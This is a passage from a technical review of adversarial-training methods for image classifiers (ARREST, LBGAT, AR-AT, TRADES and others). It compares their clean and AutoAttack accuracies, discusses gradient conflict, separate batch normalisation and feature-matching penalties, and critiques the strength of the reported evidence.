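A lower threshold replaces more attacks with noise, which raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy. A higher threshold does the reverse. At a threshold of zero, nearly every image would get noise as soon as the features moved at all, so the network would learn almost nothing from attacks during the replay epochs. If no image exceeds the threshold, replay never happens, and ARREST reduces to finetuning with the penalty.

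Suzuki and colleagues tried 30°, 37.5° and 45° on CIFAR-10, and 30°, 32.5° and 35° on CIFAR-100. Their main results use 30° on both datasets, the setting that most favours clean accuracy. They summarise the trade-off with their own measure, ARDist, and with the sum of the two accuracies.

Raising the threshold doesn't increase robustness indefinitely. With WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, finetuning with the penalty and no replay scores 50.20% under AutoAttack, the same as ARREST at 30°. Any robustness gained at intermediate thresholds must therefore disappear as the threshold rises further. TRADES's β covers a wider range, from nearly standard training to strong robustness with much lower clean accuracy. But trying a new β requires a full training run, whereas trying a new φ takes only 20 epochs because all settings can start from the same standard network.

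### Results from an independent implementation

Waseda and colleagues report that ARREST has no official implementation, so they copied its scores from the ARREST paper. As a result, their comparison has no ARREST score for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 or for Imagenette, and agreement between the two papers' ARREST scores doesn't count as a replication.

Zhou and colleagues did train the method themselves. They also trained the versions without replay and without either constraint, on three datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy:

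| Dataset | Network | AFT | AFT + RGKD | ARREST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 83.93% / 45.48% | 84.71% / 46.09% | 85.71% / 46.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.42% / 48.49% | 88.54% / 49.57% | 88.42% / 49.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 60.83% / 21.96% | 65.54% / 22.92% | 67.00% / 21.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10 | 64.92% / 23.59% | 68.50% / 25.28% | 69.52% / 24.55% |
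| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 52.75% / 16.76% | 57.17% / 16.68% | 60.36% / 12.58% |
| Tiny ImageNet | WideResNet-34-10 | 57.17% / 18.02% | 60.92% / 19.01% | 65.07% / 16.67% |

The penalty raises clean accuracy in all six rows, by up to 4.7 points, and AutoAttack accuracy in five. On CIFAR-10, AFT's scores with and without the penalty are within 0.7 points of the original scores.

Replay does less well. With WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, where it originally added 1.7 points of clean accuracy to the penalty, it has no benefit here, and ARREST reaches 88.42% on clean images instead of the original 90.24%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, replay raises clean accuracy by 1.0 to 4.2 points but lowers AutoAttack accuracy by 0.7 to 4.1 points. It therefore exchanges robustness for clean accuracy without improving the trade-off between them, and for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack accuracy falls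 by more than clean accuracy rises.

This isn't a strict replication. Zhou and colleagues give an initial learning rate of 0.0025, a tenth of the original, and average the weights during training. With smaller steps, the features should drift less, so fewer images would cross the threshold. That could explain why replay has no effect in one row, but not the loss of robustness in the others. Without official code, it is hard to tell whether the original gain depends on the learning rate or on a detail the paper omits.

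Zhou and colleagues also tracked the largest difference in any one of the student's features between x and x', which tended to grow during finetuning with all three methods. It ended at 0.453 for ARREST and 0.236 for AFT alone. Matching a frozen network thus did not bring the student's own responses to x and x' closer together. LBGAT had a similar result, with the lowest agreement of the methods that Waseda and colleagues compared. The largest feature difference is a flawed measure, though, because it also grows when all activations get larger. ARREST's penalty permits this because it depends only on direction.

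Their own method, Adversarial Fine-tuning via Disentanglement (AFD), keeps the penalty and drops replay. It adds two linear layers after the student's features. The first learns to extract the part of those features that points to the most probable wrong class. The second learns features that are far from that part and close to the frozen network's features. After training, the second layer merges into the classifier, so the final network is no larger.

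With WideResNet-34-10, AFD reached 88.08% clean accuracy and 51.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and 68.51% and 27.62% on CIFAR-100. In the same experiments, its clean accuracy was lower than ARREST's by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 point on CIFAR-100, but its accuracy under attack was higher by 2.2 and 3.1 points.

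## Why a second network helps, and whether it is needed

LBGAT and ARREST take their targets from a network trained on clean images, and both reach much higher clean accuracy than TRADES or MART. Cui et al. and Suzuki et al. attribute this to the student inheriting the second network's decision boundary or features, which suit clean images better. Waseda et al. instead think a second network helps mainly by avoiding two problems that arise when one network processes both x and x'. The penalty works against the classification loss, and the batch normalisation layers have to handle both clean and adversarial images. If they are right, a single network without these problems should do just as well.

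### Gradient conflict

Waseda and colleagues start from a plain single-network loss:

loss = α · CE( f(x'), y ) + β · CE( f(x), y ) + γ · D(z', z)

where z and z' are the latent representations of x and x', and D is the cosine distance. The gradient of the penalty is a sum of two parts, one for each representation. With sg for stop-gradient,

∇D(z', z) = ∇D(z', sg(z)) + ∇D(sg(z'), z)

The first part, which Waseda and colleagues call "purification", moves the adversarial features towards the clean ones. The second, "corruption", moves the clean features towards the adversarial ones. For a single linear layer with weights W, the adversarial features are z' = z + Wᵀδ, where z is the clean features and δ is the input perturbation. Purification shrinks the disturbance Wᵀδ, while corruption adds some of it to z.

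Two losses conflict when the dot product of their gradients is negative, because a small gradient step on one raises the other. Waseda and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the penalty and the classification loss during training. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the similarity averaged 0.06 with the full penalty, and more than 40% of the parameters were in conflict. Minimising only the corrupting part produced strong conflict, while minimising only the purifying part raised the similarity to 0.68.

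The 40% figure is weak evidence because two unrelated gradients would have opposite signs on about half of the parameters by chance, and the paper reports about half across different batch sizes. The separate measurements are better evidence, since they suggest that a helpful part and a harmful part roughly cancel out. The plain loss also achieved almost perfect agreement between clean and adversarial features, with a cosine similarity of 0.9985, but its features separated the classes poorly.

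In TRADES, the similarity was negative in many layers. The three-class example shows why, using a derivation from Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*. Write m for the clean logits and n for the adversarial ones. The gradients of KL(p‖q) are then

- on adversarial logit j: q_j − p_j
- on clean logit j: p_j · Σ_k p_k · [ (m_j − m_k) − (n_j − n_k) ]

With p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), a downhill step pushes the logits in these directions:

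| Class | Clean logit, from cross-entropy | Clean logit, from KL | Adversarial logit, from KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.300 | −0.246 | +0.300 |
| Strongest wrong class | −0.200 | +0.225 | −0.300 |
| Other wrong class | −0.100 | +0.021 | 0 |

On the clean image, the two losses push every logit in opposite directions. At β = 6, the penalty's gradient on the correct logit is almost five times as large as the cross-entropy's. A stop-gradient on p removes only the middle column. The effect on a real network is milder, because the same weights produce the outputs for both x and x', so an improvement on x' partly carries over to x.

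### Batch normalisation for two kinds of image

A BN layer rescales the activations, then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time, it uses running averages of the mean and variance from training. If a unit's activation averages 1 on clean images and 3 on adversarial ones, a shared running average of 2 centres neither group.

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, proposed that clean and adversarial images belong to different domains, and gave each its own BN layers. Waseda and colleagues adopt this view and call the harm from shared layers the mixture distribution problem. In their runs, the distance between clean and adversarial features grew during training, and the running means fluctuated more with shared layers than with separate ones.

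Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, agree that separate layers help but dispute the reason. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with equal cross-entropy losses on x and x' and no penalty on disagreement. They then separated only the statistics, or only the learned scale and shift. The table gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, for the layers that process adversarial images:

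| Statistics | Scale and shift | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.06% / 7.03% | 93.70% / 0.48% |
| Separate | Separate | 82.77% / 46.19% | 61.84% / 23.14% |
| Shared | Separate | 81.86% / 44.63% | 60.02% / 23.43% |
| Separate | Shared | 85.49% / 42.96% | 55.91% / 10.64% |

A separate scale and shift recovers nearly all of the robustness at both budgets. Separate statistics recover almost as much at 8/255 but less than half of the robustness at 16/255. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also normalised adversarial images with statistics from clean images, and the network stayed about as robust. They found that the original evidence for two domains was flawed because it compared statistics from layers with different scales and shifts. With the same scale and shift, the clean and adversarial statistics were nearly identical, and the gap was no larger than the one between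 clean images and images with random noise.

They conclude that the network needs a few separate parameters for each of its two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness. As evidence, they gave a network with shared BN layers two separate final layers, which raised AutoAttack accuracy at 16/255 from 0.48% to 16.50%. Adding a KL penalty to the network with shared layers worked better, giving 68.86% clean accuracy and 23.60% under AutoAttack. This probably explains why TRADES works at all with shared BN layers. With a penalty, sharing layers does much less harm, though separate layers can still help.

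### How AR-AT works

The method that Waseda and colleagues propose is AR-AT, short for "Asymmetric Representation-regularized Adversarial Training". It makes four changes to the plain loss:

1. A stop-gradient on the clean features leaves only the purifying part of the penalty.
2. A predictor h, a small network with two linear layers, transforms the adversarial features before the comparison. Adversarial features shift from epoch to epoch as the attack adapts to the weights, and the predictor is meant to absorb some of that variation.
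3. Clean images pass through their own BN layers during training. All other layers are common to both kinds of image.
4. The weights of the two classification losses adjust automatically.

With f_c for the network with the clean BN layers and z_c for its features, the loss is

loss = α · CE( f(x'), y ) + β · CE( f_c(x), y ) + γ · D( h(z'), sg(z_c) )

At test time, AR-AT uses f to classify every image, without the predictor or the clean BN layers. Earlier methods with separate BN layers did best when given information about whether an image was clean or attacked, which isn't available to a deployed classifier.

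The weight α is the share of clean training images that f_c classified correctly in the previous epoch, and β is 1 − α, so the emphasis moves to attacked images as clean accuracy improves. With WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, this rule gave 52.72% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The best of five fixed settings gave 50.35%, but its clean accuracy was 0.9 points higher. With ResNet-18, the rule did about as well as the fixed settings. The complete method also applies the penalty at several of the later layers.

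AR-AT is fairly fast to train. A batch took 0.140 seconds with ResNet-18, compared with 0.122 for AT and 0.183 for LBGAT. However, Waseda and colleagues attribute the difference from LBGAT to its attack, which they say maximises KL divergence and so has to process x as well as x'. This supports the earlier inference that the α = 0 version of LBGAT kept the TRADES attack. It also means that the extra time doesn't come from having a second network. AR-AT's memory saving is a clearer advantage. But unlike a separate teacher, AR-AT needs BN layers, which Transformers lack.

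### What each component contributes

Waseda and colleagues added the stop-gradient and the separate BN layers to the plain loss, alone and together. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy:

| Stop-gradient | Separate BN | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 82.93% / 46.50% | 86.25% / 41.17% | 60.23% / 19.66% | 61.70% / 20.72% |
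| Yes | No | 82.47% / 45.21% | 86.60% / 42.04% | 61.55% / 20.15% | 61.82% / 19.76% |
| No | Yes | 84.35% / 47.96% | 87.13% / 47.31% | 62.41% / 22.45% | 62.72% / 24.32% |
| Yes | Yes | 85.51% / 49.30% | 88.27% / 47.98% | 67.04% / 22.25% | 67.87% / 24.46% |

The stop-gradient alone improved both clean and AutoAttack accuracy in only two of the four settings. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it lowered both, even though gradient similarity rose from 0.06 to 0.68. With WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100, it raised clean accuracy by 0.1 points but lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.0. Removing the gradient conflict is therefore not enough, and gradient similarity is a poor predictor of a network's accuracy.

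Separate BN layers alone raised both clean and robust accuracy in every setting, with gains of 1.5 to 6.1 points under AutoAttack, and left the gradient similarity close to zero. Adding the stop-gradient raised clean accuracy by about 1 more point on CIFAR-10 and 5 more on CIFAR-100, with little effect on robustness in most settings.

Waseda and colleagues attribute the stop-gradient's need for separate BN layers to a weaker penalty. Without its corrupting part, the penalty lets clean and adversarial features drift further apart, so shared BN layers fit them less well. They did observe the larger distance. Another possible reason is that the stop-gradient commits the network to copying its clean features, which helps only if those features are good.

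The predictor contributes less. With the other two components in place, it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.51% to 86.29% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.46% to 52.40%. Without the stop-gradient, it slightly lowered accuracy under PGD.

### TRADES with one-way gradients

The most direct test of the explanation applies the same two repairs to TRADES. One-way TRADES, which Waseda and colleagues call Asym-TRADES, keeps a KL penalty on probabilities but adds the stop-gradient and the separate BN layers. They trained it with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

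| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| One-way TRADES | 85.62% | 48.58% |
| One-way TRADES without stop-gradient | 82.13% | 48.97% |
| One-way TRADES without separate BN | 80.90% | 49.93% |
| LBGAT | 85.50% | 49.26% |

One-way TRADES gains 4.4 points of clean accuracy over TRADES at the same robustness. It comes within 0.1 points of LBGAT on clean images and 0.7 points under AutoAttack. LBGAT's scores in this setting had a standard deviation of almost 0.5 points over five runs, so a difference this small could well be due to chance.

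Unlike TRADES, One-way TRADES also has a cross-entropy term on x' and reverses the order of the KL divergence. These differences probably don't explain the gain, because clean accuracy falls back to 80.9–82.1% when either repair is missing. Removing a repair also makes the network slightly more robust, so part of the gain in clean accuracy comes from giving up some robustness.

The result shows that a single network can match LBGAT in this setting. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 with both repairs also came close to LBGAT. Its clean accuracy was 1.2 points higher and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.9 points lower. But similar scores don't prove that LBGAT works for the same reason.

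LBGAT's penalty updates its teacher as well as its student. It therefore doesn't fit Waseda and colleagues' suggestion that separate networks act like a stop-gradient because no gradient flows between the clean and adversarial branches. That explanation does hold for BGAT and ARREST, whose teachers are frozen. As the earlier worked example showed, LBGAT's matching loss can push the teacher's correct logit down more strongly than the label loss pushes it up. LBGAT therefore has the corrupting gradient too. The gradient acts on the teacher's weights rather than the student's, but it still affects the targets the student learns from. Mi and colleagues' result with TRAIN is consistent with this reading, since clean accuracy rose when the matching loss no longer updated the teacher.

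A more basic difficulty is that AR-AT's clean branch is itself a good teacher. Waseda and colleagues tested a trained AR-AT network on CIFAR-10. With the clean BN layers, it reached 92.84% clean accuracy but only 1.98% under PGD. With the main BN layers, it reached 87.93% and 52.13%. The clean branch therefore behaves almost like a network with standard training, even though it shares all its convolutions with the robust branch. The findings of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues make this less surprising, because the clean task has its own scale and shift parameters.

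Separate BN layers could therefore help by supplying better targets, as the explanation based on the teacher's knowledge would predict. One-way TRADES shows that the teacher doesn't need its own convolutions, but the quality of the teacher's responses may still matter.

### Sharing weights between teacher and student

Cui and colleagues had already tried to merge LBGAT's two networks, with worse results. On CIFAR-100, they made the teacher and the student share their convolutions and kept only the BN layers separate. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy:

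| Training | Separate networks | Shared convolutions |
|---|---|---|
| LBGAT+TRADES (α=0) | 70.03% / 27.05% | 64.89% / 24.02% |
| LBGAT+TRADES (α=6) | 60.43% / 29.34% | 60.62% / 27.26% |

With α = 0, sharing convolutions between the two branches lowers accuracy by 5.1 points on clean images and 3.0 points under AutoAttack. The merged network had no stop-gradient, so the corrupting gradient also reached the student's weights through the shared convolutions. This makes the drop weaker evidence for a separate teacher than it appears.

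In AR-AT's ablation with WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100 and separate BN layers, leaving out the stop-gradient also lowered clean accuracy by 5.1 points. The exact match is probably a coincidence, since the losses are different, but gradient conflict could plausibly account for most of the clean accuracy lost by merging the networks. It doesn't account for the drop in robustness, because the stop-gradient changed AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.1 points. Merging the networks also replaced LBGAT's small ResNet-18 teacher with a branch of the larger student, which may have contributed.

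Waseda and colleagues ran a similar test on their own losses by varying how many layers the clean and adversarial branches share. The plain loss, and AR-AT without separate BN layers, were much less robust with shared weights than with two separate networks. AR-AT with both repairs did slightly better when the branches shared everything except BN. Testing LBGAT with shared convolutions and a stop-gradient would be an easy way to connect the two sets of results.

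*D2R* (2025) keeps the second network. Like LBGAT, it trains a guide network alongside the robust one, but its matching loss combines squared error with KL divergence. It reports better clean accuracy for the guide and better robustness for the other network, so letting the two influence each other doesn't always harm the guide.

### A different recommendation about asymmetric gradients

Splitting KL divergence into a squared error and a cross-entropy also leads to advice that at first seems to contradict AR-AT. The squared error, which acts only on the clean logits, is

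¼ · Σ_j Σ_k sg(p_j · p_k) · [ (m_j − m_k) − sg(n_j − n_k) ]²

The cross-entropy acts only on the adversarial logits. In TRADES, the squared error is thus the corrupting part and the cross-entropy the purifying part.

AR-AT's remedy is to remove the gradient on the clean side. Cui, Zhu and colleagues keep it and let the squared error update the adversarial side too, so the student still benefits from the squared error when the teacher is frozen. An ablation of LBGAT suggests that the squared error is useful. When Cui and colleagues replaced it with KL divergence, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 88.22% to 88.00%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 57.55% to 56.10%.

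The two remedies are more compatible than they look, because both give the adversarial side a larger share of the update. In Waseda and colleagues' formulation, one-way TRADES puts the adversarial probabilities first in the KL divergence. Only the squared error then remains after the stop-gradient, now on the adversarial logits, so the penalty is similar in form to LBGAT's.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues tested their changes one after another in adversarial training on CIFAR-100:

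| Loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Equivalent sum of two losses | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| + squared error updates both sides | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| + flatter weights | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| + flatter weights, averaged over each class | 65.76% | 31.91% |

The first two losses have identical gradients, so the difference between their scores is a rough estimate of the noise. Updating both sides changes the score by about the same amount, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the weights.

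The flatter weights are the products p_j · p_k raised to the power 0.4. With clean probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the pair of the correct class and the strongest wrong class originally has seven times the weight of the pair of wrong classes, and the power reduces this to 2.2 times. The student therefore learns more about how the wrong classes relate. Averaging over all images of a class also makes the weights less dependent on any single prediction, which may be wrong. These gains involve neither a second network nor a stop-gradient, and they suggest that the information in the targets matters. But the power of 0.4 also makes every weight larger, so a stronger penalty may explain some of the improvement.

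### Why robust teachers can fail

Adversarial distillation provides separate evidence on how much the targets matter. The student learns to match the probabilities of a trained network that is already robust. This teacher has its own BN layers, and the student's loss doesn't update it, so neither of the two faults can arise. Yet a more robust teacher often produces a less robust student.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace this to training images that the student can't learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 models of each architecture, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and looked for images that all 60 misclassified at their most robust epoch. They found 5,217 such images for ResNet-18 but only 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10, so whether an image is unlearnable depends on the network as well as the image.

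Their theory uses a two-layer network and two useful features, one of which the student cannot represent. If the teacher is confident on images that contain only this feature, the student can match it only by memorising the random noise in those images. An attacker can then exploit this noise, and the robust error on new images stays at about one half or higher. If the teacher is undecided on these images, the student has little to memorise and the robust error tends to zero. The student learns the other feature in both cases.

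The experiments agree with the theory. Lee and Chung compared two robust teachers across five distillation methods. They measured how undecided each teacher was on the unlearnable images by its entropy, which can be at most 2.3 for ten classes. The averages for the students were:

| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | Clean | AutoAttack | Loss of robust accuracy after its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
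| 0.059 | 84.33% | 40.68% | 7.23 points |
| 1.882 | 85.10% | 50.59% | 0.53 points |

The two teachers differ in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of confidence. But across a larger collection of public models, a teacher's entropy on these images correlated strongly with the student's robustness, while the teacher's own robustness correlated negatively with the student's.

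Changing the teacher thus moved AutoAttack accuracy by ten points although neither fault was present, so a teacher must contribute more than avoiding the faults, at least when it is robust. This is less certain for clean teachers. A network with standard training is usually confident on almost all its training images, including those the student can't learn robustly, so the theory would predict problems for a frozen clean teacher such as BGAT's.

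This may explain why letting the teacher adapt helped LBGAT's robustness. The matching loss can lower the teacher's confidence where the student cannot match it, as in the earlier worked example. The corrupting gradient might then be useful on images that are too hard for the student, even though it lowers clean accuracy elsewhere. One-way TRADES weakly supports this, since restoring that gradient lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.4 points. Comparing the entropy of BGAT's and LBGAT's teachers on the unlearnable images would be a better test.

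### An experiment that would decide

To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to change the information in the targets without reintroducing either fault. CIFAR-100 is the best place for it, since the clean teacher's advantage is largest there. Every run would use the same student architecture, attack, distance measure and label loss, and only the source of the targets would change:

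| Source of the targets | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| The student's own clean branch, with stop-gradient and separate BN | One network without the two faults |
| A frozen clean teacher with the student's architecture | Separate convolutions |
| The same frozen teacher, with the probability left over from the correct class spread evenly over the wrong classes | The teacher's knowledge of how classes relate |
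| A teacher that starts from the same weights but also learns from the matching loss | Adaptation to the student |

The third run best separates the two explanations, because its targets keep the teacher's confidence in the correct class but contain nothing about which wrong classes resemble the image. If a second network helps only by avoiding the faults, this run should match the first two in clean accuracy. If the teacher's information about class similarity matters, the third run's clean accuracy should fall well below that of the unmodified frozen teacher. Each run would need several random seeds to rule out chance differences.

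## Whether the penalty belongs on predictions or internal features

TRADES and MART compare probabilities, LBGAT compares logits, and ARREST and AR-AT compare internal features. The argument for predictions is that they are all a user sees, so if a classifier gives x and x' the same correct answer, it doesn't matter whether its inner layers respond alike. The argument for features is that they contain more of what a network has learned about an image, so a student that matches a clean-trained network's features can preserve more of that network's knowledge.

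### What each penalty leaves free

A penalty on probabilities fixes the logits only up to a shared constant, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves for a student that matches a teacher. A penalty on logits also fixes this constant but still constrains the features only loosely. On CIFAR-10, the last layer of WideResNet-34-10 computes 10 logits from 640 pooled features, so the features can change in at least 630 independent directions without affecting any logit.

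A penalty on features covers those directions too, but it doesn't fully determine the prediction. ARREST's student keeps training its last layer, so the same features can lead to different logits. Cosine distance also ignores the length of the feature vector, which affects how confident the prediction is.

### Swapping the target in ARREST

Suzuki and colleagues finetuned WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 without noisy replay, using three kinds of target from the same frozen network. One was an attention map, which sums the absolute activations of all 640 features at each of the 8 by 8 positions and rescales the result. This reduces 40,960 numbers to 64, and the map shows where the network responds but not what it responds to.

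| What the student matches | Weight of the penalty | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 87.54% | 48.74% |
| Logits | 1 | 87.45% | 49.62% |
| Attention maps | 2 | 87.70% | 49.05% |
| Features | 50 | 88.52% | 50.20% |

Penalising features works best on both measures, beating the penalty on logits by 1.1 points on clean images and 0.6 points under AutoAttack. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the other two penalties are weak because they do not act on the features directly.

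A simpler explanation is that the weight on the logit penalty was too small. The weight of 1 comes from LBGAT, where it multiplies a squared error. The ARREST paper changes the target but does not mention a new distance, so the logit penalty probably uses cosine distance, which is much smaller. In the earlier LBGAT example, the mean squared error between the two networks' logits was 1.147 and their cosine distance was 0.148. Clean accuracy with logit matching is almost the same as with no penalty, as expected if the penalty is very weak.

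When Waseda and colleagues raised the weight of AR-AT's feature penalty from 10 to 100 with WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 89.21% to 91.29% and accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 48.71% to 52.24%. With ResNet-18, the same change lowered both. Testing each target at a single weight therefore can't establish which is better. ARREST's logit run also kept the student's label loss, although LBGAT did better without it.

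Softer targets might also have helped. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) starts from a clean-trained network, as ARREST does, but uses that network's predictions as labels. It adjusts these labels by dividing the network's logits by a number, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature of 2 would turn the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into (0.52, 0.28, 0.20), which are easier to match under attack. The paper reports that this combination reduces the drop in clean accuracy, so finetuning is compatible with prediction targets.

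### AR-AT with each kind of penalty

One-way TRADES is AR-AT with a penalty on probabilities instead of features. Waseda and colleagues compare it with the complete AR-AT and conclude that features can work better. Their ablation also includes a simpler feature version that is closer to one-way TRADES. All three results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Penalty | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
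| Probabilities (one-way TRADES) | 85.62% | 48.58% |
| Features of one layer, without predictor | 85.51% | 49.30% |
| Features of several layers, with predictor (complete AR-AT) | 87.82% | 49.02% |

The complete method has 2.2 points higher clean accuracy than one-way TRADES, but the simpler feature version has no advantage on clean images. The simpler version's 0.7-point lead under AutoAttack is small, given that the complete method's score had a standard deviation of 0.47 points over five runs. Most of the gain therefore comes from the additions to the feature penalty. How much the predictor contributes is unclear, because the paper reports both 86.29% and 87.23% clean accuracy for what appears to be the same configuration.

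These additions are still a practical reason to put the penalty on features, because a network has many inner layers to match but only one output. The predictor's hidden layer is also a quarter as wide as its input, which is reasonable for 512 features but would leave only two or three units for ten logits.

### A comparison with tuned weights

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tuned the weight of the prediction penalty separately, which makes the comparison fairer. The setting is certified training, which produces networks whose robustness a verification algorithm can prove. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. The student was a seven-layer convolutional network, and its teacher had the same architecture and had gone through AT. Each cell gives clean accuracy,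 then certified accuracy, on CIFAR-10:

| What the student matches | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.51% / 63.50% | 54.46% / 35.42% |
| Predictions | 80.61% / 63.65% | 54.76% / 35.20% |
| Features | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% |

Penalising features did better than penalising predictions on all four measures, by 0.3 to 1.0 points. These are single runs, and the prediction version used the teacher chosen for the feature version, so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

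De Palma suggests that feature matching helps because the student can learn a last layer very different from the teacher's. On this view, features are a better target partly because matching them constrains the prediction less.

The result may not carry over to methods with a clean-trained teacher. When De Palma used one at 2/255, the student's certified accuracy was 62.52%, compared with 63.50% without a teacher. Together with the AR-AT results, this makes features a slightly better choice than predictions, but the advantage is at most about a point when other settings are similar.

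### Which layers to match

ResNet-18 consists of four stages and WideResNet-34-10 of three, each with several blocks of layers. Waseda and colleagues applied AR-AT's penalty at different places on CIFAR-10. The last option in the table matches the output of every ReLU in the final stage, a ReLU being the function that sets negative activations to zero. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD:

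| Layers matched | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer only | 86.28% / 51.78% | 88.87% / 52.50% |
| Last two stages | 87.35% / 52.27% | 88.95% / 50.74% |
| Every block in the last stage | 87.16% / 52.27% | 89.50% / 51.76% |
| Every ReLU in the last stage | 87.93% / 52.13% | 90.81% / 52.72% |

Matching every ReLU in the last stage raises clean accuracy by 1.7 to 1.9 points over matching only the penultimate layer, and barely changes accuracy under PGD. Including an earlier stage lowers the larger network's accuracy under PGD by 1.8 points. The choice of layers is worth tuning, because clean accuracy for WideResNet-34-10 varies by almost two points even among choices within the last stage. Waseda and colleagues say the exact choice is not critical as long as the layers are late, but acknowledge that it is unclear which layers to use in a new architecture.

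In certified training, moving the penalty one layer earlier lowered clean accuracy from 81.55% to 80.84% and certified accuracy from 64.60% to 63.11%. De Palma attributes these drops to the teacher guiding less of the network, since the penalty has no effect on the layers after it. AR-AT avoids this problem by matching several layers.

Transformers raise a further difficulty for AR-AT because they use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance within each image instead of over a batch. Clean and adversarial images therefore can't distort each other's statistics, but they still share the learned scale and shift. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of image would help. In the earlier experiments on batch normalisation, separating only the scale and shift recovered most of the lost robustness, so the same change would be natural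 to try in Transformers.

Feature matching doesn't need batch normalisation. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) discusses FARE, which finetunes the image encoder of CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing their features with those of written descriptions. FARE trains the encoder on attacked images to match the features of the original, frozen encoder, without using labels or the text encoder. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained on the class names of one dataset and overfitted to that dataset. Features are the more natural target for CLIP because users can choose new classes after training, so there is no fixed set of predictions to match.

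### Whether more invariance makes a better classifier

If invariance were valuable in itself, networks with more similar clean and adversarial features should be more accurate. The table sets the similarities that Waseda and colleagues measured in the penultimate layer beside their ResNet-18 accuracies on CIFAR-10, with their plain single-network loss as the "naive penalty":

| Training | Cosine similarity | Clean | AutoAttack |
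|---|---|---|---|
| Naive penalty | 0.9985 | 82.93% | 46.50% |
| TRADES | 0.9693 | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| AR-AT | 0.9450 | 87.82% | 49.02% |
| AT | 0.9423 | 83.77% | 42.42% |
| MART | 0.9390 | 82.15% | 47.83% |
| LBGAT | 0.9236 | 85.00% | 48.85% |

The six networks rank differently by feature similarity than by clean or AutoAttack accuracy. LBGAT has the least similar features but ranks second on both accuracies, while the naive penalty has almost identical features and ranks fourth on one and fifth on the other. Similarity has a rank correlation of −0.31 with clean accuracy and −0.20 with AutoAttack accuracy, and with six networks neither differs meaningfully from zero.

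TRADES also produces more similar clean and adversarial features than AR-AT does, although only AR-AT penalises differences between them. A penalty on predictions evidently affects the inner layers too. AR-AT's predictor and stop-gradient may explain its lower similarity, since both weaken the constraint that clean and adversarial features match.

Like the network with constant predictions described earlier, a network with constant features would be perfectly invariant, with a similarity of exactly 1, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be only 10%. The classification loss prevents complete collapse, but a strong penalty can still push the features of different classes closer together. This may have happened with the naive penalty, where the features separated the classes poorly.

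Cosine similarity can also miss the changes that matter. Suppose a network gives a cat the features (10, 1, 0) and a dog (10, 0, 1), and its last layer tells them apart by comparing the second and third features. An attack that turns the cat's features into the dog's succeeds, yet the similarity is 0.990 because the large first feature hasn't changed. The similarity can also fall when the prediction is unaffected. If a network gives an image the features (1, 0) and its last layer doesn't use the second one, an attack that produces (1, 1) doesn't change the prediction but lowers the similarity to 0.707. A better measure would compare the change under attack with the distance between classes, or count only the directions that affect the logits.

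A classifier can be too invariant. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that robust classifiers were more vulnerable than undefended ones to attacks that change what an image shows without changing the classifier's answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) traces the problem to the perturbation budget, which doesn't match human perception. If the budget allows a change that alters the correct label, training for invariance teaches the network to ignore that change. This is a stronger objection to large budgets, such as the 0.3 used on MNIST, than to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where people barely notice the changes.

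### Letting responses change smoothly

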